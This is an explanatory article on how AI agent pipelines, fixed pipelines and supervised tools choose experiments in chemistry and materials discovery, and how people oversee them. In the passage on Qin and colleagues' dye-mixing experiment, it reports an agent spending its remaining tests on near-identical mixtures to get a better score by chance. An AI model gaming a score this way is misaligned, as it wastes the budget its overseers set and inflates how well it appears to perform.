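# Autonomous AI agent pipelines and supervised tools in scientific discovery: how they decide and how they are overseen

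## What is an agent pipeline, and how does it differ from a supervised tool?

An agent pipeline is a research system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides which scientific program to run next in a search for candidates, meaning new molecules, materials or experimental conditions to test. A supervised tool is software that helps with the same search by doing what a person asks and returning the output to that person, who reviews it before anything else happens. Chemists have used supervised tools since the 1960s. The best-known early agent pipelines date from 2023, when two research groups connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to chemistry software and laboratory robots. The two kinds of system often contain the same programs, but they differ in who picks the next step and in how much happens before a person reviews the results.

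### One search, done three ways

Suppose a scientist wants a new alloy that will not break down into other compounds. *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) is a set of test environments for this problem, mostly using compounds of three, four or five metals. It judges stability by the convex hull, the surface formed by the lowest energy per atom that known compounds, alone or mixed, reach at each proportion of elements. A candidate on or below the hull is stable because no known compound or mixture offers a lower energy to decay to. Compounds slightly above the hull sometimes last anyway, as diamond does, so *MADE* by default also counts candidates up to 0.1 electronvolts per atom above it.

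A scientist working with separate programs chooses a composition and gives it to a generative model, a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data. The model returns crystal structures, which specify the positions of the atoms. A filter then removes structures that duplicate a known material or whose atoms sit impossibly close together. A simulator can compute from physics how each remaining structure behaves, including its energy, but an accurate calculation is slow. She therefore first runs a surrogate model, which quickly estimates what the simulation would show. A selector ranks the candidates using these estimates and returns the next one to test.

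The oracle is the test itself. It takes in a candidate and returns the result that the study treats as the answer, whether that comes from a simulation or a physical measurement. The number of oracle tests a researcher can use is her budget. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) explain in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* that an oracle in computer science is always right. A "noisy" oracle may return a wrong answer. Scientific oracles are noisy, and some are only stand-ins. Malik and colleagues ran 150 searches of 50 tests each for every method in their main comparison, far too many for slow simulations, so they used a neural network as the oracle, one more accurate than the surrogate. The compounds they report as "stable" are those this network predicts to be stable.

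Each program in the scientist's chain is a supervised tool, because she reads its output and decides whether anything else runs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls such software an AI scientific assistant, and *From Automation to Autonomy* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls it a tool. "Supervised" here means overseen by a person. It is unrelated to supervised learning, which *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) defines as learning from labelled data to map inputs to known outputs. A surrogate model trained by supervised learning may still run unattended all night in a pipeline.

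A fixed pipeline joins the same programs with a script. People set the order and the rules, then start the run. One of Malik and colleagues' pipelines generates 1,024 structures from across the possible compositions and ranks them with the surrogate. Others begin with a planner, which chooses the region of the search space to explore, and pass its choice to a generator, which proposes candidates. One planner is a short rule that picks the composition farthest from everything already known or tested. Another is a language model, GPT 5.1, which receives the compositions and results so far and picks the next composition to explore. That pipeline is still fixed because the language model doesn't control which program runs next.

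In an agent pipeline, unlike a supervised tool, the model chooses what to do next. A language model only produces text, so it cannot run a simulation by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it the goal, the list of available tools and the history of the run. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next request. A language model working in this loop is an agent. The agent that Malik and colleagues built can pick a composition, generate structures, score them with the surrogate, or search a store of earlier candidates that it never tested. It can do these things in any order, any number of times, before it uses one of its 50 tests.

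Malik and colleagues put the whole problem into one formula. Let s₁ to sₜ₋₁ be the candidates tested so far and E₁ to Eₜ₋₁ their energies. A policy π turns that history into the next candidate:

sₜ = π(s₁, E₁, …, sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

The best policy finds the largest number of new stable materials within the budget. The formula applies equally to a scientist, a script and an agent, because π can be a person's judgement, a written rule or the output of a language model.

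People easily confuse agents with closed loops, which are searches in which each result influences the next choice. A script that ranks a thousand structures once and tests them from the top down is not a closed loop, because the results don't change what it tests next. It would become one if it updated its surrogate model after every test and used the new predictions to pick the next candidate, which requires no language model. Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that picks the next test from predicted values and their uncertainty, works this way. It is commonly used to choose experiments in self-driving laboratories, which combine automated equipment with software that selects the next experiment. King's definition of a self-driving laboratory requires the loop to include selecting and interpreting experiments, so automated equipment alone does not qualify.

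### Four ways to supervise

A person can supervise any of these systems in four ways, and one project may mix them.

Supervision is closest when a person does or orders each step. The language models that Zheng and colleagues class as tools are supervised this way. They act on explicit instructions within one stage of the research, and a person usually has to validate their output. This is slow, but some scientists prefer it. Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026) report in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* that some members of their groups still copy scripts by hand between an online chat and a computing cluster, although an agent could do it for them.

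Approving a plan takes less time. The system drafts a plan and stops at an approval gate, which it cannot pass until a person agrees. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, put such gates between the stages of a research project, so that an unresolved objection or thin evidence sends the work back a stage. They tried this approach on a few completed cases and say that these do not establish a general gain in reliability. The reviewer also sees only what is ready when the system reaches the gate. As King points out, software can translate a valid experimental design into the wrong instrument commands, and someone who approved the design would have had no chance to see the error.

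A person can also let the system run and step in only when there is trouble, but someone or something has to notice the trouble. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote code for analysing a caffeine sample at a remote automated laboratory. The code ran successfully, but the results showed that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample. An alarm triggered only by software crashes would have missed this. Boiko and colleagues concluded that such laboratories need automated quality control.

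The last option is to review everything afterwards. Reviewers then rely on the audit trail, a record of actions, inputs and results from which others can reconstruct the run. King wants every scientific claim to have a machine-readable audit trail that includes which contributions came from people and which from machines. Even with a good record, the budget has already been spent by the time of the review, and in a closed loop an early mistake may have influenced every later choice.

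How closely a system is supervised does not show how capable it is. A very capable system may be closely supervised for safety or legal reasons, as King notes, and a poor one may run unsupervised.

### From DENDRAL to the agents of 2023

DENDRAL, the oldest system discussed here, was a supervised tool. A person could easily see why it had ruled something out, and on that point it still compares well with newer systems. It began at Stanford in 1965, when the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem on which to study how hypotheses form. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, the records of an instrument that breaks molecules apart and sorts the fragments by mass. Lederberg wanted a way to identify unfamiliar compounds on Mars.

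Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe DENDRAL's method as plan, generate and test. A planning program derived constraints from the data, a generator listed the structures that satisfied them, and a testing program predicted each structure's spectrum for comparison with the real one. In a demonstration of the generator, a chemist entered ten pieces of information about a compound, beginning with its formula, C₁₂H₁₄O, and the program returned 47 possible structures. If a list was too long, the chemist could add constraints and run the generator again.

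DENDRAL's developers proved that its generator's algorithm was complete and free of duplicates. If a structure was missing from the output, a constraint must have excluded it, and the chemist could read the constraints. A modern generative model gives no such assurance, since it proposes whatever resembles its training data. Encoding the chemistry in DENDRAL's inspectable rules took experts thousands of hours. The team also expected its programs to keep notes as a laboratory assistant would, including a trace of the reasoning steps, and became convinced that helping scientists was a more realistic goal than replacing them.

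DENDRAL worked on data that people gave it. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. The robot scientist Adam, which King's group put into service at the end of 2005, also chose its own experiments. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* points out that the automated facilities known as biofoundries and cloud laboratories carry out a human operator's instructions. A robot scientist also forms the hypotheses and designs the experiments.

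*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a search for similar genes in other organisms to propose matches, then ran growth experiments to test them. People only needed to supply yeast strains and consumables. Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The team later verified three of these conclusions with manual experiments and found support in the literature for six more.

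The review also turned up a mistake. Adam had concluded that one gene encodes an enzyme called glutaminase, and tests with 11 compounds supported this. But the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same results. Adam could not consider this alternative because its model contained nothing about that kind of regulation, so people with knowledge from outside the model had to raise it. The gene may do both jobs.

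Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs. Williams and colleagues describe how it tested a random part of a compound library, confirmed the promising results, and fitted a surrogate model that predicted activity from structure. It then chose further compounds in batches of 64, favouring those with high predicted activity or high uncertainty. Eve could not make new molecules, so it could search only the library that people had stocked. Both robots ran in closed loops and were quite autonomous. Neither used a language model, and the order of operations was fixed in advance, so they were fixed pipelines in the terms used here.

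Language models came into use in agent pipelines in 2023 with Coscientist and ChemCrow, which two groups developed independently. Boiko and colleagues built Coscientist by giving GPT-4 commands to search the web, run Python code, consult documentation and carry out an experiment. In its main test, the researchers supplied a liquid-handling robot with a set of reagents and asked for two well-known reactions. The agent looked up the reactions, chose reagents, calculated quantities and wrote the robot's program. The program used the wrong name for a heating module, which the agent corrected after consulting the documentation. Chemical analysis found both target products. People moved the plates by hand, but according to Boiko and colleagues no human decision-making was involved. That is a fair description of the run itself, though people had chosen the reactions and the reagents on the plate.

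ChemCrow appeared as a preprint the same year. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools and a set format of thought, action, action input and observation. After each requested action, text generation paused while a program ran the tool and returned the observation. Through IBM's robotic platform, the agent made an insect repellent and three known catalysts. When the platform rejected a procedure as invalid, a fault that typically needs a person to fix it, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the platform accepted it. The agent automated choosing and ordering the tools, though Bran and colleagues write that somebody with access to the same tools could have used them one at a time "with likely the same result".

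Dral and colleagues surveyed agents for computational chemistry and found four that appeared in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 40 more by 8 August 2026. Most of the early ones followed a predefined sequence of tasks, so they were close to fixed pipelines, whatever their developers called them. Many of the newer ones choose their next step based on earlier results, and some write their own code. Dral and colleagues relied on descriptions in papers and did not run the systems, and two of the 61 are their own.

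For the alloy search, the decisions fall out roughly like this:

| Who sets… | Scientist with supervised tools | Fixed pipeline | Agent pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| the goal | The scientist | People, before the run | People, before the run |
| the search space | The scientist, who can change it at any time | People, before the run | People set the limits; the agent chooses where to look inside them |
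| the next step | The scientist | A rule written beforehand | The agent, from the results so far |
| the stopping point | The scientist | The budget, or a rule written beforehand | The budget; in open-ended tasks, often the agent |
| the acceptance of a result | The scientist, at every step | A preset threshold, then a person's review | A preset threshold or the agent's own conclusion, then a person's review |

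## How does each kind of system decide what to try next?

Scientists, scripts and agents all decide many times in a run which candidate to send to the oracle next, based on the results so far. They differ in how they choose and in how much of the choice another person could have worked out beforehand.

### The policy, the history and the budget

The policy π, which turns the history of tested candidates and their energies into the next candidate, is one part of the notation that Malik and colleagues use for the alloy search. S is the search space, which contains every crystal structure the run allows. O is the oracle, B is the budget, and t counts the tests from 1 to B. H₀ is the set of materials known at the start, which the researchers took from a public database called the Materials Project. In each round the policy picks a candidate sₜ, the oracle returns its energy Eₜ, and the candidate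 joins the known materials:

Eₜ = O(sₜ)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {sₜ}

The run ends after test B. The score is the number of new candidates that lie on the convex hull or no more than the tolerance ε above it. The program redraws the hull after every test, so a very stable new candidate can lower the hull, and a candidate that counted as stable at test 10 may no longer count at test 50.

The budget covers only oracle tests, so a policy may generate thousands of structures and score them all with the surrogate without using any of it. Malik and colleagues assume that the oracle accounts for nearly all the resources a search uses. This is reasonable for laboratory experiments and slow simulations, but less so for their own runs, where the oracle is a fairly fast neural network.

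A policy may also include chance. Many draw at random at some point, so the same history can lead to different next candidates.

### One round of a fixed pipeline

In one of Malik and colleagues' fixed pipelines, the planner is a rule that favours unexplored compositions. It lists every allowed composition and measures how far each one lies from the nearest composition already tried, or from the nearest pure element. It then multiplies that distance by a weight. An untried composition has a weight of 5. For a composition with n earlier attempts, of which a share r succeeded, the weight is

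w = 0.7 / (n + 1) + 0.3 (1 − r)

One failed attempt gives a weight of 0.65 and one successful attempt gives 0.35. The planner therefore picks an untried composition over one that failed once, unless the untried one lies almost eight times closer to its neighbours. Once the planner has tried everything, the rule favours compositions that failed over those that worked. A chemist might well object to that, and could do so before the run because she can read the rule.

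The generator then produces 32 structures with the chosen composition. A filter can remove duplicates and any structure with two atoms less than 0.5 ångströms apart. The selector in this pipeline picks one structure at random. The oracle returns its energy, the planner updates n and r for that composition, and the next round begins. Malik and colleagues used the duplicate and distance filters for the agent and for the pipeline that ranks structures with the surrogate. Adding them to the other pipelines made no qualitative difference.

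Malik and colleagues set nearly all of this in advance, in their code and in configuration files that anyone can rerun. They took the 0.5 ångström limit from earlier work on another generative model. But no written rules specify which structures the generator produces, so even a fixed pipeline has a part whose output a person cannot work out by reading the code and configuration files.

### One round of an agent

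Before each test, Malik and colleagues' agent receives a summary of the untested candidates in its store, the results of the last 20 tests and a list of known stable materials. By the fiftieth test, the agent no longer receives the 29 oldest results, although any stable materials among them remain on the list. For each test, the agent has up to ten steps to choose a candidate. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and requests one of seven tools.

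In one possible round, the agent lists the compositions in its store and finds only a few structures for one that has recently given good results. It generates more, scores them with the surrogate and looks at the top five. The scores are poor, so it tries a neighbouring composition, scores again and submits the best structure to the oracle. Only the oracle call uses up a test. The agent can also skip the generator and write a crystal structure itself, atom by atom. Instead of using the surrogate, it can score candidates by novelty or with a language model.

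The designers of the fixed pipeline decided that every test would come after one batch of 32 structures from one composition. The agent decides during the run whether to generate structures, how to score them, whether to follow the scores, and when to stop searching and use a test.

In the agent, the model also decides how to balance exploring new compositions with returning to promising ones. The fixed pipeline sets this balance with the numbers 5, 0.7 and 0.3. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to balance the two but no numbers, so the result depends on the model. When Malik and colleagues changed the model but kept the prompt and tools, DeepSeek v3.2 found stable materials that were more spread out in composition than those Claude Sonnet 4.6 found (an average distance of 0.82 against 0.62).

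People still set the elements, the oracle, the budget, the tolerance, the list of tools and the ten-step limit. The software also checks every new batch for duplicates, whether or not the agent requests it. Within those limits, the agent did about as well as the best fixed pipeline.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization, unlike the fixed pipelines above, takes account of how uncertain the surrogate is. It is the main alternative for people who want a search that adapts to its results but still follows a written rule. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe its two parts as a model of current beliefs and a rule for acting on them.

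The model is usually a Gaussian process, which fits a whole range of plausible curves to the data instead of a single one. For any untested set of conditions x, it gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is small near conditions that someone has already tested and grows farther away. The rule, called an acquisition function, turns the two numbers into a score, and the candidate with the highest score goes next. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, use expected improvement as their standard example:

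EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − y_best)]

Here f(x) is the unknown true result at x, y_best is the best result so far, and E[…] is the average over the model's probability distribution for f(x). A result worse than the current best counts as zero rather than as a loss, so uncertainty can raise a candidate's score.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts a yield of 72% for one recipe, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and 65% for another, with an uncertainty of 15 points. The expected improvement is about 2.0 points for the first recipe and 3.8 for the second, so the system tries the second next even though its predicted yield is lower. If the second recipe's uncertainty were only 5 points, its expected improvement would fall to about 0.4, and the system would try the first instead.

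Before any of this can run, people define the search space and its limits, supply some initial experiments and decide what number to maximize. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write that this last choice sometimes matters more than the algorithm, since the method can only improve the number it is given. People also choose the kernel, the part of the model that determines how quickly results can change with conditions, though software usually fits the kernel's scale to the data.

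The search also depends on the prior mean, the value that predictions return to far from any data. A high prior mean makes the search more likely to try unexplored regions, while a low one keeps it close to what has already worked. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a version that redraws this value at random in every round so that the search doesn't get stuck. This version produced high-quality films of strontium titanate after 44 growth runs.

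In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an ordinary program runs the optimization loop and an agent sets it up and supervises it. The system records the acquisition score, prediction and uncertainty for every suggestion, so people can look up the numbers behind each choice.

However, standard Bayesian optimization is a poor fit for a search for many different stable crystals. Malik and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly developed the method for problems with a single best answer and a few continuous variables, such as temperature and pressure.

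### Three ways to build an agent

Malik and colleagues' agent is the simplest kind, one model with a fixed set of tools. A reviewer can check each tool once, before the run, and then easily see what the agent did from a log of named actions and their settings. It is harder to establish why the agent chose those actions, because nobody can recalculate a choice from the model's written reasoning the way they can recalculate an expected improvement.

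A short tool list is informative only if the tools are narrow. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with just two tools. One submits the next experiment and the other runs any Python code the model writes, so it is hard to predict from the list what the agent will compute.

A second approach divides the work among several models. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MASTER. Its main test problem was to find, from 28 metals, an atom that binds carbon monoxide with a strength in a given range when placed on a copper surface. Design agents pick a metal, simulation agents prepare a quantum-mechanical calculation for it, and a reviewer agent checks whether the result is in range. If it isn't, the design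 agents choose again.

Rothfarb and colleagues compared four arrangements of the design agents, with a single agent as the baseline. In "peer review", two agents each proposed a metal and an arbitrator settled disagreements. This brought no clear gain. The two proposers agreed in about 60% of runs, and their disagreements were mostly random. Having one agent draw up a shortlist and another rank it worked better, saving up to about two tests per search compared with the single agent. Adding an agent that filled in an expert-written form for each metal on the shortlist worked slightly less well. The best form used rough categories such as "safe bet" and "high risk", while forms that required numerical predictions made the results worse.

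The reported saving of up to 90% of simulations relative to trial and error appears to be based on how many tests each method needs before success is almost certain. If four of the 28 metals are suitable, random picking finds one after about six tests on average, so the typical saving is smaller. The metals are also well studied, and the test program looked up energies the researchers had already computed.

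Separate roles help a person check the work because each handover leaves a document. Before a simulation can run, one agent answers eight yes-or-no questions about the atomic structure, and a reviewer agent accepts the structure only if every answer is yes. In one case involving osmium, the first attempt had two layers of copper instead of six, the second had the carbon monoxide upside down, and the third was correct. The log shows where each mistake arose and what feedback led to the correction. Human experts judged the final structure correct in 97.2% of 180 such runs.

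The drawback is much more text to read, some of which only appears to be independent checking. Every design agent ran on GPT-5, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that they are right.

The third approach lets the model write the workflow itself. *MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move. Its agent writes a program to predict how tightly small "guest" molecules bind to a larger "host" molecule. The agent's next attempt is therefore a new version of the program rather than a new molecule.

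In each round, a code-writing agent produces a Python program with four stages: preparing the molecules, bringing the simulated system to a steady state, running the main simulation and analysing the output. Another agent repairs crashes but may not change the scientific method. Three other language models, each assigned a specialism, criticize the program before and after it runs. The software combines their votes into a score between 0 and 1, giving more weight to confident models and to those whose earlier predictions proved accurate. A score of 0.3 or less counts as a fail but doesn't stop the simulation. Only technical failures stop it, such as a failed code check, an unstable simulation or a timeout.

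Wang and colleagues also gave the same underlying model 15 ready-made tools in place of free code. They compared each version's ranking of guest molecules with the experimental ranking, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On one host, the free-code version scored 0.56 and the better tool-based version scored 0.28. On a second host the scores were 0.20 and 0, and on a third both scored 0.47. These scores come from only ten, five and six molecules respectively, and their confidence intervals run from below zero to 1, so the comparison only suggests an advantage for free code. The researchers then used the best program to rank ten new molecules and measured the top one in the laboratory. It bound about four times as tightly as a strong reference compound, but they did not test the other nine.

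Code is in one respect the easiest record to inspect, because it contains every step that led to the result and anyone can rerun it. Small revisions are also easy to follow. In one trial, an automatic check found that neighbouring parts of the simulation overlapped too little for a reliable estimate, the analysis specialist proposed a safeguard, and the code-writing agent changed one line. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the programs are often long and idiosyncratic in style, which makes them harder to audit. Each new program also needs its own review by someone who knows both the chemistry and the programming, whereas a reviewer can approve a fixed tool once.

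### What can a supervisor predict before the run?

A supervisor can sometimes know everything about a fixed pipeline's run in advance except the results. The pipeline that ranks 1,024 structures with the surrogate is not a closed loop, so she could print the full list of 50 candidates before the first test. With the rule-based planner, she cannot know the whole sequence in advance, but she can work out which composition would come next for any hypothetical set of results. Chance affects which structure of that composition goes to the oracle.

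Bayesian optimization can be tried out in advance in the same way. Given the settings and some invented data, the software will show what it would test next. The supervisor can see whether it tends to explore new conditions or stay close to those already tested, and adjust it if she disagrees.

Agents allow less, as Qin and colleagues' experiment illustrates. They had a laboratory robot mix food colouring and water to match the light absorption of a target mixture, with 48 tests per run. Bayesian optimization chose the mixtures in three runs, and an agent based on Claude Opus 5 chose them in three others. The researchers labelled the variables x and y, so the agent had no indication that it was mixing dyes.

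All three agent runs began by testing equal amounts of the four liquids, and then each liquid alone. The runs then differed in how many times the agent ran code (12, 13 and 33) and in the kinds of curves it fitted. It never used the Bayesian optimization software available to it. Once it had concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise, it used many of its remaining tests on nearly identical mixtures, to try to get a better score by chance. Nobody had programmed this strategy, so a supervisor who wanted those tests used for something more useful would have had to anticipate it.

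The agent matched its three targets after 10, 23 and 11 tests. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 tests for the first two and never matched the third. Each method ran only once on each target, which is too little evidence to rank them. Bayesian optimization also began with 12 random mixtures, more than the total number of tests the agent needed for either the first or the third target.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measures how much an agent's behaviour varies when a run is repeated, using 8,000 runs of four models on identical inputs. The average number of different action sequences per task ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models. Models were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. This is partly because harder tasks produce both more variation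 and more errors. Still, a supervisor could use a few trial runs to identify tasks on which an agent is unreliable.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that the order in which an agent calls its tools is much more consistent than the settings it gives them. If so, a supervisor of the alloy search could expect the agent to generate, score and submit, in that order, without knowing which alloys it would pick.

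An agent's prompt is not always enough to predict what it will try, even when the instruction is simple. Rothfarb and colleagues told one agent to choose metals completely at random, and it still favoured the heaviest metals in its early picks. A more predictable agent can also be slower to find an answer. When they had GPT-5 search for a metal that binds carbon monoxide weakly, it started with silver, a wrong answer, in nearly every run on its lowest reasoning setting. On the highest setting, it started with gold, a correct answer, in about a third of runs. Its first choice was harder to predict, but the average search took 2.6 tests instead of 3.5.

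MDForge gives a supervisor the least to examine in advance. The supervisor can know the four stages, the time limits and the conditions that will stop a run, but not the program, which the agent has yet to write. The first chance to read the program comes just before the simulation starts, when, in Wang and colleagues' design, a panel of language models reviews it.

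## How much do people still do in systems called autonomous?

People still do a great deal. In three laboratory systems that developers or journalists called autonomous in 2026, people chose the goal, set the limits, supplied materials and judged the results. Robots did most of the handling, and software made many of the decisions about what to test next. Because "autonomous" can refer to any part of this work, several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy, but these often rate the same system differently.

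### Four scales of autonomy

The simplest scale, from Zheng and colleagues, has three levels. A language model is a tool when it does one defined task at a person's request, an analyst when it works through a series of tasks towards a goal a person has set, and a scientist when it takes research from hypothesis to conclusion with minimal intervention. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) adopted this scale for a two-year plan to connect automated laboratories, because the scale gives each system a specific level instead of just calling it autonomous.

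King describes how much people intervene on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, software performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests. At Level 1, it handles one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. At Level 2, it joins several tasks, but people still select among the proposals, carry information from step to step or approve what happens next. At Level 3, the system chooses and runs experiments and updates its model, but people fix the question and the set of possible actions. A Level 4 system would pose its own smaller questions within a broad field, and a Level 5 system would also decide which scientific problems are important.

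*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, sorts systems into five levels, L0 to L4, with special weight on whether people must check the results. Software at L2 may write code, run experiments and draft a paper, but people verify what it produces. An L3 system must produce credible results without routine human verification, no matter how many steps it can carry out. The survey identifies no mature L3 system.

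The BASE scale in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) has a narrower purpose. It is designed for large facilities where visiting research groups take turns using X-ray or neutron beams. A Level 1 script keeps measuring even if the sample has fallen apart. At Level 2, the instrument adjusts itself to a simple signal, as in automatic focusing. A Level 3 system compares the data with a simulation of the experiment and looks for features a scientist has specified. At Level 4, an agent plans work across many samples, but a person can veto major changes. At Level 5, the agent forms and tests its own hypotheses without human intervention.

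| Scale | Levels | What it measures | What people do at the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Tool, analyst, scientist | How many stages of research a language model handles, and how independently | Intervene minimally |
| King | 0 to 5 | How much people intervene in the research | Nothing in the discovery process |
| *AutoResearch AI* | L0 to L4 | Who controls the work, does it, validates it and answers for it | Govern and audit, with no routine checks |
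| Le Houx (BASE) | 0 to 5 | Who operates the instrument, and who or what interprets the data | Nothing during the experiment |

The same level number means different things on different scales, so a reported level is unclear unless the scale is named. Level 3 is the top of Zheng and colleagues' scale, but on King's scale, a self-driving laboratory can reach it by choosing its own experiments within a fixed question. *AutoResearch AI* treats Level 3 as a goal that no system has clearly met, while Le Houx assigns it to two systems that already control neutron experiments.

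### Why one system gets several levels

Scales of autonomy sometimes disagree because one counts the stages a system can carry out and another counts the checks people still make. Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 are programs that take research from an idea to a written paper. Zheng and colleagues cite both as work towards systems that can carry out nearly every stage of research by themselves, which is close to their definition of a scientist. *AutoResearch AI* puts both at L2 because people still have to judge whether the results are valid and new. Both descriptions can be right, since a program may complete every stage and still produce a paper that people should check before trusting.

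Other disagreements depend on how much of the physical work the rater counts. Boiko and colleagues described the work of their GPT-4 chemistry agent, Coscientist, as "autonomous chemical research". Zheng and colleagues class it as an analyst and call it semi-autonomous. King's comparison of systems lists Coscientist's automation as "full" because it could send commands directly to laboratory hardware, although people carried the plates between the machines.

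The BASE scale also has technical requirements that the others lack. A program that uses a Gaussian process to decide where to measure next, as in Bayesian optimization, can run in a closed loop and so meet King's description of Level 3. Le Houx rates one group of such programs at "2+" because they reduce uncertainty across a fixed set of conditions and don't look for a particular event. He rates ANDiE, which controls neutron measurements, at Level 3 because it uses physical models of magnetism to search for the point where a material's magnetic state changes.

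Even the speed of the experiment can change a BASE level. To follow a moving feature, Le Houx requires the system to measure, interpret and respond within a tenth of the time the feature takes to move by the smallest distance that matters:

τ ≤ (δx / v) / 10

Here τ is the total response time, δx is that smallest distance and v is the feature's speed. A crack growing at 1 micrometre per second, observed to the nearest 0.1 micrometres, grows by that distance in 0.1 seconds, so the system has to respond within 0.01 seconds. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard 10-gigabit network alone takes about 0.08 seconds. Software that reaches Level 3 on a slower process would drop to Level 1 on this crack, because it could only record what happened.

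The widest gap concerns the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, California. Le Houx places it at Level 5 and writes that its scientific loop runs entirely without human supervision. On King's scale, a laboratory is at Level 3 if people set the goal and it chooses the experiments. A journalist's account of the A-Lab at work, described below, fits Level 3 much better.

### Autonomy and ability

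The degree of supervision doesn't show how good a system is, so King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from a system's capability, reliability, risk, range of subjects and scale of work, and the importance of its discoveries. He writes that a Level 3 system may discover something important and that a Level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong work. In the alloy search, for example, the agent had far more freedom than the best fixed pipeline but did only about as well.

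Risk depends heavily on what the system controls. A wrong command in a simulation usually wastes computing time, but King points out that in a laboratory it can damage equipment, use up scarce materials or endanger people. Two systems at the same level of autonomy may therefore need very different precautions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since developers can build an agent around a very capable model and still make it consult the user often. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, reports that most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks, and recommends measuring how much user involvement an agent requests. That would be an improvement, but in laboratory work, an agent that fails to detect an air bubble in a sample won't request help, so it would appear more autonomous than one that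 detects the bubble and asks for help.

The compendium also describes a 2023 proposal that links higher autonomy to greater capability. Capability does affect how much autonomy is sensible, since few people would let a poor system run a furnace unsupervised. But developers still decide how much autonomy to allow, and they can allow too much.

### What people did in three laboratories

Three accounts from 2026 are detailed enough to show who did what. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that used language models and an updated version of the robot scientist Eve. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) is a Scientific American report on a visit to the A-Lab. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith,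 Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells.

| | Yeast at Chalmers | The A-Lab | OpenAI and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | People chose the field; software chose most of the hypotheses | People | People |
| Who set the limits? | People | People | People, partly through software that rejected invalid designs |
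| Who prepared materials? | People made stock solutions; robots filled the plates | Robots process the powders, but work stops if a starting material runs out | People prepared and loaded supplies; robots mixed them |
| Who fixed faults? | Software redid invalid plans and removed outlying measurements | Robots in some cases, otherwise a graduate student | People, after GPT-5's notes criticized inconsistent results |
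| Who accepted the result? | Software ran the statistics; researchers interpreted them | People | People, after retesting the best mixtures |

At Chalmers, the main hypotheses came from software that searched for patterns in about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, such as which strains tolerate lithium poorly, and not from a language model. The software used regression, a statistical method for relating one quantity to others, to connect these patterns with amino acid levels inside cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, each linking an amino acid to a trait such as resistance to a chemical. For each amino acid the team investigated, the system picked the hypothesis with the strongest statistical weight.

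Language models then designed the experiments. Using GPT-4o, now an old model, one agent wrote several plans and a second picked the best. A person checked the chosen plan for safety, and a third agent turned it into a file that software could convert into instructions for the robots. If the file failed a check, the system generated it again, up to three times. Robots prepared the plates, grew the yeast and processed the samples, and software analysed the growth and the chemical contents of the cells.

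People had fixed the order of these steps, so the system is closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent pipeline, although the paper's title contains the word "agentic". Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that written rules could have replaced the language models in some steps, but say that rules take time and expert effort to develop and test.

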